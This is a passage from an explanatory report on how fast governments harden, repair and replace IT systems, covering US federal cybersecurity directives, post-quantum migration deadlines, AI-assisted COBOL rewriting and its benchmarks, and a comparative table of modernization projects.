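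Scott reported in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* that civilian agencies had increased their use of strong authentication as a result, from 42 to 72 percent of all users and from 33 to nearly 75 percent of privileged users. OMB's *Annual Report* puts the figure for all users at 81 percent by 16 November.

The rise covers more than 30 days, because Scott counted from the agencies' previous quarterly figures, which FCW's *After the cyber sprint* (2015) dates to April. Agencies cut the share of users without strong authentication from 58 to 28 percent in about three months, but only to 19 percent over the next four. Thirteen of the largest agencies covered nearly 95 percent of their privileged users, but CIO Dive reports that NASA and the Labor Department missed the goal and that the Education Department's coverage fell.

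Agencies had a head start because a 2004 presidential directive had required them to issue the chip cards, and by 2015 most employees carried one. The remaining work was largely making employees use the cards.

### Website and email settings in 2017

In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 120 days to encrypt connections to all their public websites and a year to apply the strictest setting of an email check called DMARC. Without such a check, a criminal can easily send a message that appears to come from a government address.

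An agency turns the check on by adding one line to the public record of its internet domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. An agency that chooses the strictest setting is asking other mail systems to reject any message that uses its domain but fails the check. Agari, a company that sells email protection, found that about three-quarters of federal domains had this setting when the year was up.

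Adding the line takes minutes, but agencies needed the year mainly to find every outside firm that legitimately sent email in their name, such as a newsletter service, because the setting could block those firms' messages too.

### Flaws that attackers already use

In November 2021 CISA began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers were already using. Agencies usually had two weeks to fix a new one and six months to fix one from before 2021. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the average federal deadline at two to three weeks. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that CISA did not penalize those that missed a deadline.

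Organisations in general have been much slower than that. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. The figures are not specific to federal agencies, which may have done better because they had to meet the deadlines. But the IRS missed its deadline for fixing critical vulnerabilities on most of the systems auditors sampled.

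A deadline can also be too long. In July 2024 intruders entered a federal agency through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* (2025) gives the sequence:

- 30 June: the supplier released a fix.
- 11 July: the intruders broke into one of the agency's servers.
- 15 July: CISA added the flaw to its list.
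- 24 July: the intruders used the same flaw to enter a second server, while the agency still had time left to fix it.

The agency did not notice the intruders for three weeks, because nobody was continuously reviewing the alerts from its security software.

### The three-day deadline of 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, which ExecutiveGov reports replaced the 2021 directive and an earlier one on systems that face the internet. CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. Agencies now have to answer four questions about each flaw:

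- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the affected software?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability research centre, gives the deadline for every combination of answers. If at least three answers are yes, the agency has three days. A flaw on CISA's list never gets more than 14 days. Most other flaws get 14 or 60 days, but those that outsiders cannot reach and attackers cannot exploit automatically can wait until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

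For the most serious flaws, the agency also has to check whether someone has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's recommended schedule. Within two hours of the listing, staff identify which systems need checking. Within a day, they save the evidence in the computers' memory, which would be lost if the machines were switched off, and then install the fix. They analyse the evidence on the second day and report on the third.

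Under these rules, the agency that used GeoServer would probably have had to fix its second server by 18 July, six days before the intruders reached it. A deadline that starts when a flaw is listed would have come too late for the first break-in, which happened before the listing. But the new rules also allow only three days to fix some unlisted flaws, and that limit could have prevented the first break-in if the agency had acted as soon as the supplier released the fix.

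CISA tested the rules on one large agency's vulnerabilities and found that about 1 percent would have to be fixed within three days, while about 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet that deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could work that fast. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein called the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

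The 1 percent figure comes from only one agency, and even at that rate, an agency with 100,000 open vulnerabilities would have to fix 1,000 of them in three days. CISA gave agencies until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, told suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

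CISA had already applied the three-day deadline to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI said a researcher had used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of them. Wiz, a security company, found both independently. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* said a person had decided where the AI should look.

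OpenAI said it had helped coordinate two months of work on the response before the PHP developers released the fixes on 21 October. But Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release. CISA added the flaws to its list on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October, eight days after the release.

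PHP is built into many other products, so an agency may not know everywhere it runs. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP Flaws* reports that, besides installing the fixes, agencies had to coordinate with contractors and confirm that the update had reached the right machines. Version numbers did not reliably show which servers were safe.

Older versions of PHP got no official fix. CISA advised organisations using them to take their systems offline until they could update, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. Moving to a supported version may require changes to the application, which take much longer than installing a patch.

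Almost a week after the release, only about a quarter of the PHP services worldwide that revealed their version were running a fixed one. Most of the updates happened on two days, after which the pace fell sharply. The true share of fixed services is somewhat higher, because some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number.

The Metropolitan Police in London and some Dutch government services took their websites offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the site where it published its security advice. Three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The low number does not show that the patching worked, because the attack was also hard to carry out. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that attackers had to adapt it to each target's PHP version and software.

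### Zero trust and quantum-safe encryption

In January 2022 OMB gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet goals for zero trust, a security approach that gives users no special trust for being inside the agency's network. The goals included phishing-resistant sign-in, encrypted internal traffic and a complete inventory of devices. Eighteen months after the deadline, the IRS had phishing-resistant sign-in on most of its systems. But a third of the old systems in GAO's 2025 review could not adopt zero trust at all.

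Agencies have much longer to prepare for quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that computers use to agree on secret keys and sign documents. Nobody is known to have built one, but the White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) warns that adversaries may collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

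In 2022 the government aimed to remove as much of this risk as feasible by 2035. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. In June 2026 President Trump brought the deadlines forward for the most important systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reports that these systems must use quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031. Securing key agreement first makes sense because a future quantum computer could decrypt traffic recorded today, while an attacker can forge a signature only once the computer exists.

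OMB gave agencies 120 days from 24 June to write their plans and kept 2035 as the date for all remaining systems. In October NIST published guidance on which systems to change first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called 2031 "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. How late it is depends on how long the data must stay secret and when someone builds a quantum computer that can break the encryption. A background-check file that an agency sends over a vulnerable connection in 2029 may still be sensitive in 2045. If someone records the file as it is sent and such a computer exists by 2040, changing the encryption in 2030 will not protect it.

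### The British target

The British government set broader targets. It missed its goal of having its critical functions "significantly hardened" by 2025. It also promised that all government organisations would be able to resist known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030.

In January 2026 the government conceded in its new Government Cyber Action Plan that the 2030 target was not achievable either. The plan created a central Government Cyber Unit and provided about £210 million. Even if all of that went to the 228 legacy systems that departments knew of in March 2024, each would get less than £1 million, which is too little to replace many of them.

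Checking compliance with the American orders was easier than judging whether a government function is "significantly hardened". Agencies could count the employees who signed in with a card, and Agari could read the domain records from outside. Reviewers judging a government function have to examine many controls on each of its systems.

| Order | Deadline | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication (US, 2015) | 30 days | 42 percent of users in April, 72 percent in July, 81 percent in November |
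| Strictest email setting (US, 2017) | One year | About three-quarters of domains at the deadline |
| Exploited vulnerabilities (US, 2021) | Two to three weeks on average | Organisations in general fixed 26 percent in 2025, with a median time of 43 days |
| Zero trust (US, 2022) | September 2024 | At the IRS, 93 percent of systems had phishing-resistant sign-in by March 2026 |
| Critical functions "significantly hardened" (UK, 2022) | 2025 | Missed |
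| Most urgent vulnerabilities (US, 2026) | Three days, for all agencies from 7 December 2026 | Too early to measure |
| Quantum-resistant encryption (US, 2026) | 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, 2035 for the rest | Not yet due |

### Why some changes take weeks and others take years

Most employees sign in through a directory, a central system that holds everyone's accounts. When an administrator changes the directory's rules, the change applies to every program that relies on it. Similarly, one line sets the email check for every message from a domain.

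An old application may have its own list of passwords, or its own encryption written into the code. For each application, someone has to find that code, change it, test it and agree on a time for an outage. If an agency had as many systems as the IRS and each needed two weeks of work, one engineer would take about 13 years. Ten engineers could finish in about 16 months, but only if they all understood the old code, and few engineers do.

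Quantum-resistant encryption requires many changes of this slower kind. Programmers can make the next change easier by having each application call a shared layer of software that chooses the encryption method. The agency can then change the method in one place, but programmers first have to connect every application to the layer. Estonia benefited from similar preparation when the encryption method on its identity cards failed, because the chips already supported a second one, elliptic curve cryptography. A large quantum computer would break both methods.

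Central changes are also risky, because a mistake reaches everyone at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A three-day deadline gives agencies less time to catch a faulty update.

### Where these orders stop

CISA designed the 2026 directive mainly to protect the edge of an agency's network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that, according to CISA, intruders already inside often use valid passwords and badly chosen settings instead of software flaws. Patching does not remove these intruders, so CISA recommends dividing up the network, tightening settings and requiring phishing-resistant sign-in.

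An agency can also put a central sign-in page in front of an old application without changing its code. This stops an outsider who has only a stolen password, but the application may still trust anyone who gets past the page.

Under the new rules, an agency can extend a deadline by disconnecting a system from the internet. Suppose an unlisted flaw has a three-day deadline because outsiders can reach the machine, automate the attack and take total control. If the agency takes the machine offline, the deadline becomes 60 days. This is useful for an internal records system, but a benefits website has to stay online.

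Flaws that can be left until the next major upgrade may remain in an old system for a very long time, perhaps until 2035 in the Indian Health Service's patient records. A shorter patching deadline does not speed up the permanent fix for flaws that only modernization can remove. OMB's encryption memo addresses a similar problem by prioritizing systems that cannot support the new methods for replacement or retirement, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*.

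The exploited-vulnerability list also helps little with code that an agency wrote for itself. Each flaw on the list has a public reference number, and researchers and suppliers normally request these numbers for products that many organisations use. A flaw in a benefits program that one agency wrote in 1985 will probably never get one. No supplier will fix it either, so the agency has to find and repair the flaw itself.

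## Rewriting old government code with AI

To fix a flaw in a benefits program, an agency needs someone who understands the code. AI models can now read COBOL, explain what it does and rewrite it in a newer language. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said teams using AI could modernize their COBOL "in quarters instead of years". Fortune (2026) reports that shares in IBM, which sells mainframes, then had their biggest one-day fall since October 2000. If Anthropic's claim holds for government systems, past replacements are a poor guide to how long future ones will take.

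### Social Security's plans

The US Social Security Administration would be a hard test of that claim. It uses COBOL in all 162 subsystems that work out retirement benefits. In 2016 GAO reported that the complexity of this software was causing cost and schedule problems in one of the agency's modernization projects. The agency issued a multi-year plan to rebuild its systems in October 2017, but by February 2025 it had not finished modernizing the beneficiary system on GAO's 2019 list.

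In 2025 Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wanted to move much faster, replacing the agency's mainframes and rebuilding their functions in a new programming language within a few months. MS NOW's *DOGE’s new plan to overhaul the Social Security Administration*, an opinion piece about the report, predicted that this would fail because so many earlier modernizations had. It noted that the agency had been modernizing continuously since 1982, and argued that COBOL on a mainframe might still be the right choice for much of its work. The agency paid about 70 million people in 2023, so a new system that made a mistake for one in a thousand would affect 70,000 people.

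DOGE does not seem to have carried out the plan. In *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, Hager (2025) reported that DOGE had ignored upgrades the agency urgently needed. He drew on dozens of insiders and 15 hours of interviews with Leland Dudek, the agency's former acting head. It is unclear whether the agency has since moved any of the 162 subsystems off COBOL, but officials would have had good reason to announce it if it had.

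In 2026 they announced other kinds of improvements. In January the agency said people could use their online accounts at any hour, according to Hindustan Times' *Social Security reveals ‘significant’ improvements for Americans*. The accounts had previously been unavailable for 29 hours a week. In June its chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, described a chatbot that finds the relevant policy document when an employee asks a question. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* reports that employees had sometimes used Google for this because the agency's own search worked so poorly. Employees can use the chatbot to look up a policy, but a programmer rewriting the system also has to know what the code does, which may differ from the policy.

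### How an AI-assisted rewrite works

A pension might pay $1,500 a month after 30 years of contributions, and proportionally less after fewer. An agency using AI to rewrite the pension's COBOL program would go through six steps.

1. Recover the rules. An AI tool reads the code, maps which programs depend on one another and traces where each figure comes from. TechRadar's *COBOL modernization no longer requires years of consultant work* reports Anthropic's claim that its programming tool, Claude Code, can do this across thousands of lines. For the pension, the tool should find that the program divides the years of contributions by 30 and multiplies the result by $1,500.
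2. Write a specification. The tool describes in plain language what the program does. Officials compare the description with the law, because the code may contain an old mistake. If it does, they have to decide whether to correct it or keep paying people the same amounts.
3. Generate new code. A coding assistant writes a new program, for example in Java, from the specification. The new program can be simpler than the old one, but it will lack any rule that the specification missed.
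4. Compare outputs. Staff do a parallel run on real cases and investigate every difference. AI can write many of the tests, but in Anthropic's description people still decide whether the tests are sufficient.
5. Move the data. AI can help to write the conversion programs, but it cannot tell from the code whether a claimant's recorded date of birth is right. In October 2026 Social Security said it had corrected millions of records in its database of Social Security numbers, according to Robles (2026), in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*. New code would not have corrected them.
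6. Cut over. If possible, the agency does this one part at a time, so that a fault affects only that part.

In IT Brew's *How IT pros should handle the great COBOL transition*, Paul Holland describes steps 2 and 3 in much the same way and stresses that the process is "not autonomous". Holland is chief technology officer of Astadia, which helps organisations leave their mainframes.

People need to check the specification carefully, because if one model misreads a rule and then writes both the code and the tests from its own description, the tests will pass despite the mistake. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) tests AI-written descriptions of COBOL by running the original program to check individual claims. An agency could catch such mistakes the same way before anyone writes new code. It would need a working copy of the old system and test data that covers the unusual cases.

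### How rounding can change a pension

COBOL rounds a result only when the instruction specifies rounding. Otherwise it drops the decimal digits that do not fit, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e COBOL* explains. Many newer languages handle those extra digits differently by default, so a translated program can look right and still calculate a different amount.

Suppose someone has contributed to the imaginary pension for 20 of the 30 years. The law requires keeping two decimal places of 20/30 and dropping the rest, which gives 0.66. The old program stores the fraction in a field with two decimal places, so it follows this rule even though no instruction mentions it.

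| Program | Fraction used | Monthly pension |
|---|---|---|
| Old COBOL program | 0.66 | $990 |
| New program that rounds the fraction | 0.67 | $1,005 |
| New program that keeps every digit | 0.666… | $1,000 |

Both new programs run without an error message but overpay. The one that rounds overpays for 10 of the 30 possible contribution lengths, and the one that keeps every digit overpays for 20. A programmer who tested them with 15 or 30 years of contributions would miss the error, because the fractions for those years are exactly 0.5 and 1.

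Comparing results for real pensioners would reveal this mistake within minutes, and a programmer could easily correct it. Smaller differences are harder to catch. The Canadian payroll team accepted differences of up to three cents in gross pay, a tolerance that would miss a one-cent rounding error on every cheque. The test cases may not cover a rule that applies to only a few dozen people.

### What the tests of these tools show

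Models have become much better at COBOL in two years. In 2024 a start-up published COBOLEval, a set of 146 short COBOL problems. Silicon's *Quel LLM pour coder en cobol ?* reports that GPT-4 solved 8.9 percent of them, although 48 percent of its programs compiled, meaning they were valid COBOL. About four in ten of its programs were therefore valid but did not solve the problem.

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low-resource programming languages*, published on 19 October 2026, presents two harder tests. Low-resource languages are those with relatively little code and documentation for models to learn from. In one test, a model must build a database program from scratch in each of 20 languages, and the program's answers must match those of SQLite, an existing database program. TecnoAndroid reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 72.1 percent of the tests in COBOL, up from 10.9 percent for the earlier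 GPT-5.6 Sol, though COBOL was still Astra's worst language.

The other test is closer to what an agency needs. The model moves existing COBOL programs to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust, and the new programs have to behave like the old ones. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*, a migration counts as successful only if it passes every test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.6 percent at a low reasoning-effort setting and 97.9 percent at a higher one. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 5.4 percent, but Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026) says the effort setting for that score is unknown. OpenAI has not published the test programs either, so nobody outside the company can check the scores.

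If the 97.9 percent figure is right, an agency that moved 1,000 similar programs would get about 21 faulty ones. OpenAI could identify the failures in its test because it had prepared hidden checks for each program. An agency would have to write such checks for its own programs, and for a 40-year-old benefits system that may be the hardest part of the job. OpenAI says production use "still requires expert review and testing".

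Results from outside OpenAI are lower. *Code Migration* (2026), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests whether AI models can rewrite working programs in another language, including from COBOL to Java. On 29 October 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 69.83 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.74 percent. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra, so most of the gap between 68 and 98 percent probably comes from differences between the tests. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that uses revised test suites, so the scores may change.

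Factory, which sells AI coding agents, tested models from early 2026 on old code in six languages. The models' overall pass rates ranged from 16.9 to 42.5 percent. Every model failed the same 44 tasks, 31 of which were in COBOL, although COBOL made up less than half of the test. Newer models would almost certainly do better. Large systems add a further difficulty because their programs depend on one another. In a doctoral thesis on automated code translation, Ibrahimzada (2026) concludes that it is still difficult to translate a whole repository reliably.

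### The Bun port

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, described moving 535,496 lines of its code to another language in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day. Social Security had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2018. Translating them at the same rate would take about three years and four months, and finishing in six months would mean going nearly seven times as fast. But several teams could work at once, so the number of lines alone no longer rules out a short schedule.

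Bun was much easier to move than a benefits system of the same size would be. It already had extensive automated tests, so its developers could quickly check whether a translated part still worked, and people who knew the code were still working on it. Old benefits systems often have neither advantage.

Bun also stores no claimants' records, so Sumner had no data to migrate. Developers who find a fault in a new version can go back to the previous one and report the problem publicly. But a pensioner may not notice an underpayment, and an agency that finds an overpayment has to decide whether to ask for the money back. A legislature can also change benefit rules partway through a rewrite, which doesn't happen with a developer tool.

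A company can attempt a rewrite without good tests. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran, another old language, to C++ for a European energy operator. The program had no test suite or central documentation. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the program was less than a thousandth of the size of Social Security's code. It simulates an underground reservoir, so engineers can check its results against known physical laws, but they couldn't check the amount of a pension that way.

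### More coding than releases

AI increases coding more than it increases finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that it raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent.

Some of the additional activity may be worth little, since AI makes it easy to start projects that nobody finishes. But people also have to review and test new code before they release it, and their speed at this has not increased as much. The gap is likely to be wider for a benefits system, because a faulty release can leave people without money for rent. The agency also has to train its staff and get approval from its lawyers and security officials.

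Rewritten code also needs reliable infrastructure to run on. In its reply to Anthropic's claim, IBM, which has an obvious interest in keeping its mainframe customers, argued that translation "captures almost none of the actual complexity" of modernization, because a COBOL program relies on other mainframe software to store data, process transactions and control access. Agustin Huerta of Globant, a technology services company, also told IT Brew that the infrastructure was a bigger challenge than the language, and questioned whether anyone could be confident that their new infrastructure was as reliable as a mainframe. In 2020, the mainframes in several states coped with the surge in unemployment claims while newer websites failed, which supports his view.

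An agency can avoid part of this problem by running the new Java program on the old mainframe. That would make it easier to find programmers, but the agency would still depend on the same machine and supplier.

### What agencies have finished

In fiscal year 2025, the IRS used AI tools to improve Java code it had converted from the tax master file's old code. It also lost many of its AI staff that year. The old master file was still in use in May 2026.

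In April 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it had replaced a COBOL payroll system with a cloud-based platform after eight months of work with the FAA and the Defense Department's finance service. MeriTalk's *HHS Replaces COBOL Payroll System With Cloud Platform* reports that the department mapped the old system's dependencies and tested the new one from end to end, but it does not mention AI coding tools. The eight months may leave out budgeting and procurement, and no independent audit has yet confirmed how well the new system works. If the department's account is right, it replaced the system in less than a third of the time Canada needed to change the database under its payroll software.

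So none of these three agencies has shown that AI translation can replace a core government system from start to finish. The HHS project may instead show how much an agency can gain by moving to a standard platform without having to reproduce every line of its old code. Standard platforms suit payroll better than retirement benefits, because many employers need payroll software but only one agency pays Social Security pensions.

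### Rewriting and security

A faithful translation preserves a program's mistakes along with its rules. If the old program lets any clerk change the bank account that receives a pension, the Java version will too, unless someone notices the problem and changes the specification. Moving the program off the mainframe can also create new weaknesses, because the access rules that protected it there do not move automatically. A programmer who recreates them incorrectly may expose records that were safe before.

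Social Security also has less to gain from a rewrite than the age of its code suggests. It named three systems for GAO's 2025 review and reported no vulnerabilities in them that only modernization could remove. An agency whose system does have such vulnerabilities has a better reason to risk a rewrite.

The tools may be more useful for security when an agency keeps its old code. In Factory's tests, models scored about twice as high on fixing bugs as on writing new features, and about four times as high as on migration. A programmer fixing a bug changes a small part of a working program and can see from the rest how it should behave. But these were ordinary bugs, and a model that can fix a known bug may still miss a security flaw that nobody has reported.

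An agency can also stop after the second step of a rewrite and keep the specification. If it is reliable, a new employee could use it to find out which parts of the old program handle bank details, who can change them and what else depends on them. The agency would have to protect the specification as carefully as the code, because an attacker could learn the same things from it.

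## What separates the slow cases from the fast ones

| Case | Task | Planned time | Actual time | What set the deadline | Old system switched off? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS tax master file | Replacement | Unknown | 26 years so far | Agency | No | New engine does part of the work |
| FAA controllers' workstations (1983) | Replacement | 13 years | Broken up after 11 | Agency | No | Smaller projects took over |
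| FAA pilot notices | Replacement | About 2.5 years from the outage | 3 years 3 months | Agency | Main one, yes | In use |
| FAA rebuild, first phase | Replacement | 3 years 7 months | Due December 2028 | Minister | No | Under way |
| Universal Credit | Replacement | 7 years | Over 15.5 years | Ministers | Not confirmed | In use |
| Maine unemployment systems | Replacement | Unknown | 6 years | State | Unknown | Stable in 2020, but payments late at first |
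| Nevada unemployment systems (2010) | Replacement | Unknown | 5 years | State | Unknown | Crashed in 2020; state chose to replace them |
| Unemployment system shared by Wyoming's group | Replacement | Unknown | 10 years | States | Unknown | Wyoming finished alone |
| HHS payroll | Replacement | Unknown | 8 months | Unknown | Not confirmed | Success, by the department's own account |
| Interior dam controls | Replacement | 2 years | 9 years (forecast) | Agency | No | First contract failed |
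| Indian Health Service records | Replacement | 5 years | 16 years (forecast) | Agency | No | Under way |
| Veterans' health record | Replacement | Unknown | 24 years by 2025 | Agency | No | Fourth attempt under way |
| Year 2000 dates | Repair | Almost 3 years | On time | Calendar | Mostly kept | 99.9 percent of critical systems ready |
| Canadian payroll database | Repair | Just over 2.5 years | 2.5 years | End of supplier's support | Unknown | Working |
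| HealthCare.gov | Repair | Unknown | 2 months | Start of insurance cover | Kept | About 80 percent of users could enrol |
| Interior dam controls | Hardening | Unknown | 13 months | None known | Kept | Security approval restored, with conditions |
| Estonian cards with weak keys | Hardening | None set | 65 days | Publication of the flaw | Weak keys suspended | Most active users updated |
| Estonian cards with copied keys | Hardening | None known | 16 months | None known | Keys cancelled | Done |
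| Ukrainian state data | Hardening | None set | Days for first copies, months for the rest | Invasion | Kept | Copies abroad |
| US sign-in cards (2015) | Hardening | 30 days | About 3 months | White House order | Passwords partly | 72 percent of users |
| US email setting (2017) | Hardening | 1 year | 1 year | Department's order | Does not apply | About three-quarters of domains |
| IRS phishing-resistant sign-in | Hardening | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months | White House order | Unknown | 93 percent of systems |
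| UK critical functions | Hardening | 3 years | Missed | Government target | Kept | 2030 target also dropped |

Most of the repairs and hardening took three years or less, and most of the replacements took five years or more. There are several exceptions, and no single explanation fits every case. Comparisons within one agency are the most useful, because the staff, the law and the budget process stay roughly the same.

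### Repair or replacement

CMS repaired HealthCare.gov much faster than it replaced the site's log-in system, and the Interior Department hardened its dam controls while their replacement slipped.

Replacement is slower partly because the team first has to recover the rules in the old system. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2024) describes programmes that went wrong at the outset because their budgets and timescales were impossible. A key cause was that departments had misjudged how complicated their existing arrangements were.

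Jennifer Pahlka, who worked at California's unemployment agency in 2020, told PBS that the complexity arose because legislators, officials and courts had been adding rules to unemployment insurance for almost 90 years without ever simplifying them. In August 2020, California had a backlog of 1.2 million unpaid claims. CalMatters (2023) reports that she blames these rules more than the agency's old technology. If she is right, an agency that replaces its software without simplifying its rules still has most of the hard work to do.

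The payroll projects don't fit the pattern of repairs going faster than replacements. HHS says it replaced a whole payroll system faster than Canada changed the database under its existing one. HHS could move to a standard platform, so the number of special rules may matter more than whether an agency repairs a system or replaces it.

### Deadlines

The year 2000 repair is the best evidence that a deadline nobody can move speeds up work. Estonia's two problems with card keys offer a closer comparison. Estonia dealt with the weak keys, a flaw researchers were about to publish, much faster than the copied keys, which had no deadline. But the copied keys affected far fewer cards, so they were also less urgent.

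A fixed date can also make an agency launch something that doesn't work. CMS kept to its launch date of 1 October 2013, and HealthCare.gov failed that day. *The challenges in implementing digital change* (National Audit Office, 2021) warns that shortening the schedule of a late programme is unlikely to rescue it. Ministers set a date for Universal Credit that was far too early, then moved it repeatedly.

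Departments agree to such dates, according to the National Audit Office, because a programme needs a business case early to get its money, before anyone has studied the work in detail. Digital leaders told the auditors that this encourages departments to sound more certain than they are. The year 2000 deadline, by contrast, left agencies enough time.

### Orders and money

During the year 2000 repair, OMB could hold back money for an agency's other technology projects, and Congress paid to fix problems that agencies found late. The states that tried to share an unemployment system had nobody who could make them agree, and Wyoming's partners left one by one.

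But strong authority is not enough. A single department ran Universal Credit, and its ministers could give orders and fund the work, yet the programme still finished more than eight years late.

Rules can also become stricter as they pass down through a hierarchy, as Pahlka (2024) argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*. US security law, for example, lets software teams choose the relevant controls from a menu of about 300. But managers at several levels have to approve the choice, few of them can judge it, and none wants to be blamed for leaving something out, so teams routinely have to apply all 300. Pahlka says this adds months or even years and leaves less time for the testing that would make the system secure.

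She also distinguishes mandates from priorities. Mandates accumulate, because old ones stay in force when new ones arrive, but an agency can give priority to only a few. The year 2000 repair was a priority, and the Agriculture Department stopped most of its other technology purchases for it. Britain's hardening target was closer to a mandate, since departments had no fully funded plan for more than half of their known legacy systems.

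Pahlka wants officials to have more discretion, and she argues from examples. Her essay explains how such delays arise but doesn't measure how common they are.

### Scope and connections

The FAA replaced its main pilot-notice system in just over three years but abandoned its much larger plan for controllers' workstations after 11 years. According to GAO, the FAA's modernization projects take more than 12 years on average after planning, partly because the agency did not always divide them into manageable parts.

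A project's size doesn't fully explain its delays. Interior's dam control project is very late even though the system has only 46 users. The year 2000 repair covered about 6,000 critical systems and finished on time.

Connections between a project's components may matter more than its size. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between small and large technology projects in the pattern of extreme cost overruns. They suggest that a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it, and they tested this with a simulated project of 300 components. About half had no connections, while one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component went over budget, and every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly, went over by the same amount. The total overruns were statistically consistent with a power law, as the real ones were. This makes the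 explanation plausible but does not prove it, because the researchers chose the pattern of connections themselves.

The explanation fits several of the cases here. Programmers could repair many of the date faults one system at a time, but a new tax master file has to work with more than two dozen other systems. Dividing a project into small pieces doesn't help much if the pieces stay connected. The FAA divided its rebuild into thousands of projects, yet work on one router disrupted most of its en route centres.

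### Fallbacks

Being able to return to the old system seems to make a switch safer, but there is little sign that it makes a project faster. The FAA ran its old and new pilot-notice systems side by side for more than six months before it shut down the old one. Canada's payroll team changed databases with no way to return to the old one, and that also worked.

A fallback can delay the end of a project, because an agency that can keep its old system running has less reason to shut that system down. The FAA's pilot-notice project is the only replacement in the table with confirmation that the old system was shut down. The Treasury's tax inspector general found in 2024, according to GAO, that the IRS had no specific plans for decommissioning 105 of the 107 legacy systems it had marked for retirement.

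### Staff and money

Universal Credit made better progress once it had an in-house team and a leader who stayed for ten years. At the IRS, two projects essential to replacing the master file stopped in 2022 because officials had moved the staff to other work. A GAO review found that agencies had reset the targets of 11 of 16 mission-critical purchases, for reasons that included budget cuts, hiring freezes, technical problems and delays in settling the scope.

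The IRS could not finish its new tax engine in 2024, even with its largest modernization budget. Adding staff can also slow an agency down. *Born Under Punchcards*, a review of Pahlka's book *Recoding America*, reports that each person California's unemployment agency hired during the pandemic made claimants wait longer. The review attributes this to the agency's decades-old systems.

Officials often credit steady staff and money. GAO's *Critical Factors Underlying Successful Major Acquisitions* (2011) reports what officials responsible for seven successful technology projects said had helped. Stable staff and sufficient funding were among the nine factors common to at least three projects. But the auditors did not compare these projects with failures, which may have had some of the same advantages. And one of the seven successes, the IRS's CADE 2 project to replace the tax master file, is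 still unfinished 15 years later.

### Work done beforehand

The fastest responses all relied on earlier work. Estonia's chips already supported a second encryption method, Ukraine's registers were already digital, and most US federal employees already carried a sign-in card.

The short times in the table therefore also depend on the start date used. The 30-day sprint was the end of an 11-year project that began with the 2004 order to issue sign-in cards and had reached 72 percent of users.

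Earlier work is not always necessary or sufficient for finishing quickly. Federal agencies finished the year 2000 repair on time, even though none had a complete list of its systems beforehand. The IRS had converted most of its core code by 2022, but that was only one part of replacing the old file.

### What these cases cannot establish

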